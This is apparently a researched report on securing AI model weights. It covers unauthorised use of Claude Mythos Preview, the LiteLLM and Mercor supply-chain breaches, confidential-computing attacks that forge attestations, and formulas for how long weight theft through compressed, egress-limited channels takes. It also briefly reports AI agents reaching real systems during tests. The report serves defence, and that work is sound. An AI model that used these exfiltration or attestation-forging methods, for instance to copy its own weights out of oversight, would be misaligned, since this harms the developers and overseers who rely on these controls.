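Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written working attacks. Anthropic therefore withheld it from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited access to a dozen launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their own systems first.

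Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Its source, a person familiar with the matter, supported the account with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. This material is good evidence that the group had access, but weaker evidence of how the group gained it.

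According to the source quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials and details from the Mercor leak to find the model. They apparently needed its web address. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes an educated guess based on how Anthropic wrote the addresses of its other models, and does not mention Mercor. Someone who evaluated Anthropic's models for a living might well have known the pattern anyway, so the Mercor leak may have saved the group time without being essential.

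Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed at the time how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

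The word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is misleading, because nobody has reported a theft of the model's weights. The incident was unauthorised use, which Anthropic or its vendor could end by cancelling a login.

Even so, unauthorised use can do lasting harm when a model's answers are dangerous. If someone had spent those two weeks asking Mythos for flaws in a widely used browser, they would still know the flaws after losing access. The group reportedly avoided such requests, partly to escape detection, but the safety of the release then depended on the intentions of people Anthropic had not chosen.

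David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. If 2,000 people can log in and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing that access, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%, which supports his view. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but this was a guess.

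Anthropic has since had other problems where its systems connect to those of its suppliers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that in October AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Both cases involve a boundary that Anthropic only partly controlled, though neither is evidence about who used Mythos in April.

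### How far a contract reaches

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with Mercor. Mercor used LiteLLM, which anyone can download under an open-source licence, and such licences normally disclaim all liability. LiteLLM used Trivy in the same way. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so any security promise Mercor made to Meta placed no duty on LiteLLM. LiteLLM's maintainers may not have known that Meta was relying on them.

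Large customers often try to close this gap by requiring a supplier to impose the same security terms on its subcontractors. This works when the subcontractor wants to be paid, but the publisher of free software has signed no contract and has no reason to sign one. A customer can still require its direct supplier to handle such software carefully, for instance by installing only fixed versions, and can enforce that requirement because the supplier agreed to it.

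Contracts also cover suppliers one at a time, but attackers can combine what they get from several. According to Bloomberg, the login came from the evaluation contractor and the clue to the address came from Mercor. Someone reviewing either company alone could reasonably have concluded that it could not give strangers access to Mythos. A breach at one supplier can also affect several competitors. Mercor served several leading developers, so its breach put secrets from all of them at risk at once.

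The terms of Mercor's agreements with AI developers are not public, so the effect of particular clauses has to be judged from what happened.

An audit right lets a customer inspect its supplier's security. No public account describes an AI developer auditing Mercor before the breach. An audit in February would not have found the malicious code, because it did not exist yet. If Mercor's systems accepted new software automatically, a close inspection might have found that, but an audit that reviews policies and interviews managers would probably have missed it.

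Breach-notice clauses oblige a supplier to report an incident within a set time. Mercor's breach was public by 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement. That gave Anthropic a little time to change the model's address or restrict its contractors' logins, if it knew which of its details had leaked. It is not known whether Mercor had told Anthropic. In early April, Mercor emailed the people whose records had leaked, but they did not get a full account until the letter of 25 June, 93 days after the attack.

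Even fast notice may come too late to protect stolen passwords. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM again in October, they were testing stolen cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. Notice clauses commonly allow 72 hours, about 16 times as long.

A liability cap sets the most that one party must pay the other, often a multiple of the annual fees. It does not make a breach less likely, and may make one more likely if a supplier with little to lose spends less on prevention. A cap agreed between Mercor and Meta would not limit what the workers can claim, because they are not parties to it. If a developer's training methods leaked, its loss could easily exceed any cap based on fees. A later section covers how to price a cap.

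Compliance certificates are meant to spare customers the work of an audit. The two most common are SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It is not publicly known which certificates Mercor held or whether its customers relied on them. LiteLLM obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates through Delve, a compliance start-up, according to Strike Graph. Delve was already facing allegations of what ComplianceHub.wiki calls "fake compliance". LiteLLM has since moved to another firm, Vanta, according to Infinity Compliance.

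The allegations against Delve do not show that LiteLLM's certificates were false, and an honest auditor might have passed LiteLLM too. Auditors test a sample of controls against general criteria, and a build system that fetches the newest version of a reputable security scanner could look like good practice. Customers may have been right to treat the certificates as evidence that LiteLLM had a security programme, but no auditor had examined whether its next release would be safe.

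### What technical isolation would have changed

Pinning, which means fixing the version of each piece of software, has the best evidence in its favour because this attack was almost an experiment in it. Companies were unaffected if they had pinned an earlier release of LiteLLM or used its official packaged image (a ready-to-run copy with every component at a set version). Companies that accepted the newest version during those two and a half hours received the malware. PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned. LiteLLM could also have kept the altered scanner out of its own build by pinning it.

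Pinning would not have protected a company that chose to upgrade that day. PyPI therefore also recommends a delay, such as refusing any release less than three days old. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious versions by a wide margin.

Allowing a machine to send data only to an approved list of addresses would also have stopped the theft, even after the malware was running, because the malware could not have reached the attackers' domain. Limiting the amount of data leaving the machine would not have helped at this stage, since a stolen password is a few dozen characters long.

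Storing each customer's data separately, under its own keys, could have limited what one stolen credential exposed at Mercor to a single developer's projects. How Mercor arranged its data is not public. Some exposure would have remained whatever Mercor did, because experts must read a developer's grading standard to apply it.

For Mythos, the most useful control would have been a check that each account had permission to use that model. If the reported route is accurate, either the vendor's system made no such check or the contractor's account already had permission. In the first case, only the secrecy of the model's address protected it, and the check would have blocked access even after someone guessed the address. In the second, Anthropic would have needed to tie each login to a physical device and watch for unusual use. Neither measure fully stops a contractor who enters questions for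 friends.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, started replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones, and began signing its packaged images so users could confirm their origin. Attackers still published another malicious version on 21 October 2026.

This time the cause was an old mistake, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). In May, someone at LiteLLM had accidentally published an internal tool's master key in a public code repository. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool, which held a login token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site where the company keeps its code. With that token, the attacker controlled all the company's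 code on GitHub and could then steal two engineers' tokens.

Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account that worked only on one physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to publish fixes faster, the company had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack either, since Wang points out that the owner's token could have been used to remove it.

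The March repairs were sensible, but they mostly guarded against someone publishing from outside LiteLLM's official pipeline. In October the malicious version came out of that pipeline, so a signature on it would have been valid. The attackers also reached LiteLLM's packaged images, which had been safe in March.

Users downloaded the Python version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to Wiz figures in Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

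Companies that waited three days before installing new releases would also have avoided this version. But waiting delays repairs to known flaws, so popular update tools exempt security fixes by default. An attacker who controls a project could try to pass off a malicious release as a security fix.

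## Weights on other people's machines: licence terms and protected hardware

Cancelling a login was enough to shut out the outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview, but a developer loses that option once the weights are on someone else's machine. Developers still send weights out because researchers want to study them, cloud companies host models on developers' behalf, and some customers have to keep their data on their own premises. Developers then have two safeguards. A licence forbids the recipient to pass the weights on, and protected hardware is meant to let the recipient run the model without being able to read the weights.

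### Two leaks under licence

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The models were valuable at the time because LLaMA had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. Meta's licence restricted what approved researchers could do with the files, but each approval added a person who could copy them, and people who followed the 4chan link had not agreed to the licence.

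In January 2024, a model that the French developer Mistral had given to far fewer people appeared online, where users called it Miqu. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed where it came from and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer (Dataconomy, 2024). The copy was quantised, which means its weights were stored as less precise numbers to save space. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. Even so, The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most of the first tests by users.

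Sharing the weights with only a few recipients did not prevent a leak. The customer was presumably bound by some agreement with Mistral, but one of its employees made the copy, and such an agreement does little to restrain an employee who has not read the terms or does not take them seriously.

Both leaks matter little now. Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, under a licence that allows most commercial use, and much stronger models are free to download today. A similar leak of a leading closed model would harm its owner far more.

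More recently, Fireworks AI, a host that helps other companies run AI models, told customers in November 2026 about its second breach in weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a criminal group stole account information and login secrets in the first breach. In the second, intruders got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". It is unclear from that description whether customers' weights were stolen, but the breach shows how a model owner can depend on a supplier's supplier, as Mercor's customers did.

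### Takedown requests and the doubt about copyright

Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. In the United States, a website that promptly removes a file after a copyright owner's notice avoids liability for hosting it, so websites usually comply. If the uploader objects, the website normally restores the file within 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. The link on 4chan used BitTorrent, which copies files directly between users' computers, so Meta had no single host to send a takedown request to.

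A takedown request also requires a copyright, and weights may not have one. American copyright protects original works of authorship, and the Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort and expense are not enough to qualify. In 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that the author must be human. People choose a model's design and training data, but a training program sets the values of its billions of weights.

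Developers can answer that copyright protects compiled software, which a machine also produces. The comparison is imperfect because compiled software is a translation of instructions a person wrote, and weights are not. A better argument may be that choosing training data is creative, like choosing poems for an anthology. However, readers can't see the choice of data in a list of weights the way they can see the choice of poems in an anthology.

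A developer can sue a licensee for breach of contract even if copyright does not protect the weights, but it has no contract with strangers who obtain a copy. Trade secret law can reach people who know they have received a stolen secret, but a file that anyone can download is no longer secret. If weights have no copyright, their owner may have no claim against most of the people who hold a leaked copy.

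Mensch also said that the leaked copy was watermarked. A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. If each recipient's copy carries a different mark, the owner can also work out whose copy it was, which can make a licence easier to enforce because the owner knows which customer to hold responsible. Mensch traced the leak to one customer's employee but did not say whether he used the watermark to do so. The watermark did not stop anyone from running the model, and it could not be used to retrieve the copies. A later section covers tests of whether such marks survive attempts to remove them.

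### How confidential computing protects weights

A licence leaves the weights readable on the customer's device. *Tessera* (2026) found in tests that every weight of three small models could be recovered from a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, without exploiting any flaw. The paper proposes a chip design that decrypts weights only as they enter the part of the chip that computes with them.

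Confidential computing has a similar aim for servers, and cloud companies now sell it for AI. Intel's version for whole virtual machines (software computers that share one physical machine) is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel system, SGX, protects a smaller area that holds a single program. NVIDIA extends the protection to its AI chips. A developer who wants to run a model on a host's server would typically proceed like this:

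1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted file to the host and keeps the key.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts everything this machine writes to memory, with a key that the host never has.
3. The processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
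4. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. The signed statement is the attestation. The AI chip produces one of its own.
5. The developer checks the signatures, compares the measurement with that of the approved software, and confirms that the processor's own software is up to date.
6. If everything matches, the developer releases the key over an encrypted connection. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted link.

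*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes such a setup with Intel and NVIDIA hardware, in which the weights stay protected in the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the links between chips. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which NVIDIA's H100 ran suitable workloads at close to normal speed with protection enabled. The survey also notes that the H100's protection depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor beside it, so a break in the processor's security can undermine the AI chip's as well.

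The signing key in step 4 is the most sensitive part of the arrangement. Someone who extracts it from a processor can forge an attestation for a machine with no protection, and the forgery will pass the developer's checks in step 5.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks on this hardware. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

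| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Protections affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Contents of protected memory |
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's attestation, with current DDR5 memory | Intel's attestation keys, and a signing key inside an AMD virtual machine |

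The low prices matter because defenders had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, whereas they built theirs from second-hand parts. The attacks are also quick. WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

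TEE.fail matters most for AI models because it worked on the latest processors. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran programs with no protection while passing the checks. They did not have to break into the NVIDIA chip. A developer who relied on those checks would have released the key to the weights.

In these demonstrations, researchers mostly took keys and other secrets, not AI models. However, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft recovered model weights directly by observing encrypted memory, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

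The common weakness comes from a design choice Intel made to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, early versions of SGX could protect only 512 megabytes. To cover up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted simpler encryption, in which the same data can produce the same scrambled result, and dropped some checks against tampering. A large model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so it could never have used the older, stronger design. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update.

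A stolen attestation key can also do damage beyond the machine it came from. Suppose a developer's system releases the decryption key for the weights to any genuine Intel processor that reports running the right software. A thief who has copied the encrypted file could then extract an attestation key from his own processor and use it to request the decryption key, and guards at the host's data centre could not prevent this. This is a common-cause failure, because one stolen secret defeats both the encryption and the attestation.

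### What the makers exclude, and who bears it

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand these attacks. Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and does not protect against tampering by them. It said it had described these limits in 2021, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. After TEE.fail, Intel said its position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

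The companies have a point, since any protection has limits and theirs were public, but the exclusion removes much of the protection that a customer may have thought it was buying. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, describes the technology as designed to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself", yet a cloud provider's staff can open its servers. A host also controls the operating system already, so it meets TEE.fail's second requirement.

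Suppose a developer estimates a 4% chance each year that someone will take over a host's software and copy the weights, and a 1% chance that someone will copy them through physical access to the server. The total is about 5%. If confidential computing stops nine in ten of the software attacks and none of the physical ones, the total falls to about 1.4%, and around 70% of that remaining risk comes from physical attacks, which the chipmaker has excluded. These percentages are invented, and a developer with a careless host might reasonably choose a much higher figure for physical access.

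The developer bears that remainder unless the host has agreed to take it on. A contract can require the host to guard its server rooms, supervise maintenance and compensate the developer for a theft, but it does little to stop a court or government from compelling the host to open a machine. If nobody at the developer has read the exclusion, the company bears this risk without having decided to accept it.

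Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected. It adds that the owner of a group of servers can show which ones it controls by identifying their certificates during attestation. Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept attestations only from a list of processors known to be in safe places. Either measure would stop the thief with a processor at home, but not a dishonest technician at an approved data centre. Both also require some of the trust in the host that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

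### New breaks and partial fixes in 2026

Research in 2026 made the physical threat harder to dismiss. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 of parts that works on current servers at full speed. Installing it takes one brief visit, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The researchers name data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as possible ways to get that physical access. The device makes the processor read old data as if they were new. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published a month earlier, had listed the replay of old data among the tampering the hardware detects.

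*DDRop* also tested a stronger memory setting that Intel suggested in 2025 as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers could read a victim's memory only under TDX's default setting. Under the stronger one, they could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine that they controlled. The stronger setting therefore helps a customer whose data are already inside a protected machine, but it does less for a developer deciding whether to release a key, because a thief can obtain the key with a forged attestation.

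Other attacks required no physical access, which puts them outside the makers' exclusion. All of these affected AMD:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction, by software alone, of the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors.
- *Mior* (2026) describes a way for a host's own software to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine, or to forge valid attestations.
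- *SKYFALL*, published in November, describes a flaw that lets the host's software recover data from inside the processor, including data that belong to protected virtual machines. AMD gave this flaw a CVE.

In the numerical example above, confidential computing stopped nine in ten software attacks. These results suggest that the true share of attacks stopped depends heavily on the processor model and how quickly the host installs updates. A developer can refuse to release keys to machines that report old versions, but those reports are unreliable if an attacker has stolen a root secret.

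The connection between the developer and the protected machine is another weakness. Attestation shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can silently divert a connection meant for a genuine protected machine to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A standards group is now using mathematical verification in its work on the protocol.

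In November, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building tamper resistance into the silicon of its Versal Gen 2 chips. Versal chips are adaptable chips, separate from the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP, so the change does not fix the weaknesses that the interposers exploited.

### A sealed module for weights

A more ambitious remedy is the secure weight module, a new device built only to hold and run a model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a proposal for it. The agenda is based on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither was among the ten most cost-effective priorities.

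The agenda makes a stronger claim for confidential computing than the chipmakers do. Its introduction to the subject says that weights remain secure "even against attackers with access to the underlying infrastructure", but neither Intel nor AMD promises this when attackers have physical access. The chapter on the module, however, notes that existing protections were not built for sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries.

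A secure weight module would store the weights and do all computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Users could send questions and receive answers, but the hardware would have no command for reading the weights. In the proposed design, the weights sit in a part of memory that the owner can write only once, separate from the area for questions and answers, and an independent monitor checks for invalid operations.

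The main benefit would be simplicity. Gekker and colleagues note that even the best confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, so the host's software would have much less to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the device upholds its most important guarantees. With the memory inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to break the seal before inserting an interposer.

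Most of this is unproven. The closest existing devices are hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys and contain fairly simple chips. The new module would have to enclose something close to a full AI processor. Current standards for tamper resistance were not written with state attackers in mind. The leading firms estimate that protection against such attackers will take 18 months to four years to develop, which from July 2026 means early 2028 to mid-2030. The module may therefore come too late for the task force's goal that developers be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues think the complete device is probably several years from production.

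The owner would also need a safe way to install updates and replace keys, because attackers might be able to use any method of changing the device. The largest models need many AI chips working together, so several modules would have to exchange data across links outside their enclosures, and those links would need protection too. The agenda suggests keeping the loss of speed below 10%, but no finished device has yet been held to that target.

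*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie a model to hardware. One uses tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that a copied weights file is useless on any chip except the one it was prepared for. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip. The company Taalas makes such chips, which run about ten times as fast as ordinary AI processors. The owner cannot correct such a model without making new chips, which is a serious drawback while developers replace their models every few months.

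None of these designs would prevent distillation, because a sealed model still has to give answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the module could return less detailed answers, add small random changes to them, and check for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a hardware security module can safely offer, but no comparable research exists for AI models, so how much a module's answers would reveal about its weights remains an open question.

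## Limits on outgoing data: how much they slow the theft of weights

Protected hardware is meant to stop an intruder from reading the weights. If an intruder can read them anyway, an egress limit, which caps outgoing data, slows the copying and gives the owner more time to notice.

Limits on outgoing data are unusually well suited to protecting weights because weights are so large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights, which take up 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. It estimates that the average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes, so a service with 100 million daily users would send out about 3 terabytes a day, less than one copy of the weights. Because the server does only one job, its traffic is fairly predictable, and the owner can set the limit close to what customers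 need.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data, or egress limits, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the egress limits as more experimental than many of the other controls, which followed established practice at other companies. The limits apply to the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks unusually heavy. To set the limits, the company also had to trace where its data was going, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

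Anthropic called these first limits "preliminary". In its announcement, it said it expected to reach rates so low that copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. It made a more modest claim in a February 2026 risk report, writing that the limits, part of a programme aimed mainly at non-state attackers, made copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Neither document gives the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

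A limit on outgoing data also has to cover every system from which the weights could be copied. Customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic requires outside hosts to have controls equivalent to its own, but egress limits are not among the nine controls it named in 2025. The hosts may well have such limits anyway, but if one did not, a thief could copy the weights from that host without being slowed by Anthropic's limit.

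The total across all servers also matters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a different ten-thousandth of the weights. Each server would send out very little, but the theft could be over before anyone had time to intervene.

### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues express the defender's problem in two formulas. In their model, a thief has already taken over a server and can read the weights, but can send them out only within the service's ordinary answers, to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days this takes is

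T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model in bits;
- c is the compressed size as a fraction of the original (1 for no compression, 1/32 for 32-fold compression);
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day;
- N is the number of daily users whose accounts the thief controls;
- s is the share of the bits sent to those accounts that can carry stolen data.

If the theft takes T days and the owner has the same chance p of detecting it on each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^T.

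For a service that sends only text, M is 2.88 × 10^13 bits and E is 240,000. Brown and colleagues set N at 200,000, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, because they think a larger group of false accounts would be easy to spot. They set s at 0.1 and p at 0.001. The thief can then extract about 600 megabytes a day. Stealing an uncompressed copy takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, and the thief has a 0.25% chance of finishing undetected. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model may no longer be valuable by the end of a theft that takes months or years.

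Compressing the weights makes theft much more likely to succeed. If the thief can shrink them 32-fold, copying takes about 188 days and has an 83% chance of success when the daily chance of detection is 0.1%. Raising the daily chance of detection to 1% cuts the chance of success to 15%.

Limits on outgoing data slow theft much less if the service also sends each user one image a day. A 1.5-megabyte image raises E to 12.24 million bits, 51 times the figure for text alone.

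| What the service sends | Compression | Days needed | Thief's chance of success, 0.1% daily detection | Thief's chance of success, 1% daily detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 6,000 | 0.25% | Practically zero |
| Text | 32-fold | 188 | 83% | 15% |
| Text and images | None | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| Text and images | 32-fold | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

When p is small, the chance of success is close to e^(−pT), which depends only on the product of p and T. Cutting the outgoing data tenfold therefore helps about as much as raising the daily chance of detection tenfold. In the last row, the theft is so quick that the owner would need about a 40% chance of detecting it each day to reduce the thief's chance of success to 15%.

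Speech and video weaken the limit further. With half an hour of speech per user per day, stealing an uncompressed copy of the weights would take about six days. Adding half an hour of video would cut that to less than four hours. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished images and speech to users. The language model's server would then send out little more than text, so the text rows of the table would apply to its weights. The image model's weights would still be on servers with a higher limit on outgoing data.

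Ten pages a day roughly matches usage in early 2024. If the average user now receives ten times as much text, perhaps because software agents send many of the requests, the times in the text rows all fall to a tenth of those shown.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, and existing methods keep a model close to its original quality at up to fourfold compression. These methods have to leave the model quick to run, but a thief can ignore that constraint, rebuild the weights after the theft, and then train the model a little more to repair the damage from compression.

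Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to three sizes and retrained each version on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to train the original. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing would get about 25% of answers right, and compared the results with those of AQLM, a leading existing compression method.

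| Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score, new method | MMLU score, AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5 | Not applicable |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |

At 1.15 bits per weight the model lost only 1.6 points, while with AQLM it did no better than guessing. The retraining alone cannot explain the result, because a model with random starting weights scored 25.6 after the same retraining. The labels in the paper's results table refer to the number of bits kept, so "low compression" means the smallest file.

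Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. At that ratio, theft from a text-only service takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time, or about 1% of the time if the daily chance of detection is 1%. Their worked figures use 32-fold compression, which leaves half a bit per weight, less than they tested on this model. At 0.58 bits, the model had already lost eight points. A thief who used 32-fold compression to finish in 188 days would probably have a noticeably worse model than the owner's.

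The abstract also claims up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but there is much less evidence for this. For Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, the average squared error between the original and rebuilt weights stayed very small as compression increased to 160-fold, or 0.1 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues did not fully test that model's abilities because they lacked the resources. A small average error does not guarantee a capable model, since a few badly rebuilt weights can matter more than many accurate ones.

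They did test the abilities of a model with 7 billion weights, and it lost more ability than the small one. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. The comparison is not quite fair, because they retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the small model. Still, a defender should plan for the possibility of 100-fold compression, although the demonstrated result is 14-fold, on a small model.

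### What the formulas leave out

Some of the assumptions make the defender look safer than it is. The model excludes thieves with physical access to the server, who could copy the 3.6 terabytes onto a portable drive without using the network. It also assumes that the owner has matched the network's capacity to customers' needs and inspects the format of everything that leaves. A server with spare capacity and no inspection would lose its weights far sooner.

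In the formulas, detection stops the theft immediately, and a partial copy counts as a failed theft. Real owners can take much longer to respond, as Google did with its logs of Ding's uploads.

Other assumptions favor the thief. The values of N and s are upper estimates. The daily chance of detection is assumed to stay the same however many accounts the thief uses, although 200,000 accounts should be easier to notice than 200. With 20,000 accounts, the compressed theft from a text-only service would take over five years and succeed about 15% of the time. The formulas also leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the hijacked server, which the owner might detect.

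The least certain number is p, the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues call it "highly situational" and assume that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. A daily chance of 0.1% amounts to 31% over a year, and 1% amounts to 97%. RAND says most advanced groups go undiscovered for years, which fits the lower figure better. An owner using these formulas should probably start by testing how quickly its own staff notice a simulated theft.

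### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights themselves.

The first makes the weights harder to compress. The researchers retrained a model with a penalty on similarities between rows of its weights, which compression relies on. This made compression 3–10% harder. If the compressed file grew by as much, the 188-day theft would take between 193 and 206 days, and the thief's chance of success would fall only slightly, from 83% to no lower than about 81%.

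The second defence keeps changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers. For example, two sets of weights in the attention layers matter only through their product, so a server can change both in ways that cancel out. If it does this regularly, pieces that a thief copies on different days should not fit together. But the product never changes, and Brown and colleagues showed that a thief can use it to convert the pieces to a common form. In their test, a single layer recovered its performance after a few dozen training steps. Relearning the whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still make theft more difficult, but they concluded that it is insufficient alone.

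Forensic watermarks were the most promising of the three. The researchers hid a 128-bit mark in one layer of the model that records where and when the server loaded that copy. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one AI chip. After retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the mark without error.

A watermark changes neither T nor p, so it does not slow a theft, but it is worth having because it requires little and helps trace a stolen copy. The test of the watermark was also mild. Brown and colleagues did not deliberately try to remove the mark, though someone who has stolen weights worth billions would have strong reason to. They also report no test of whether it survives the heavy compression their own scenario depends on. Their repair training after compression used 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the watermark test.

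### Checking a server's answers

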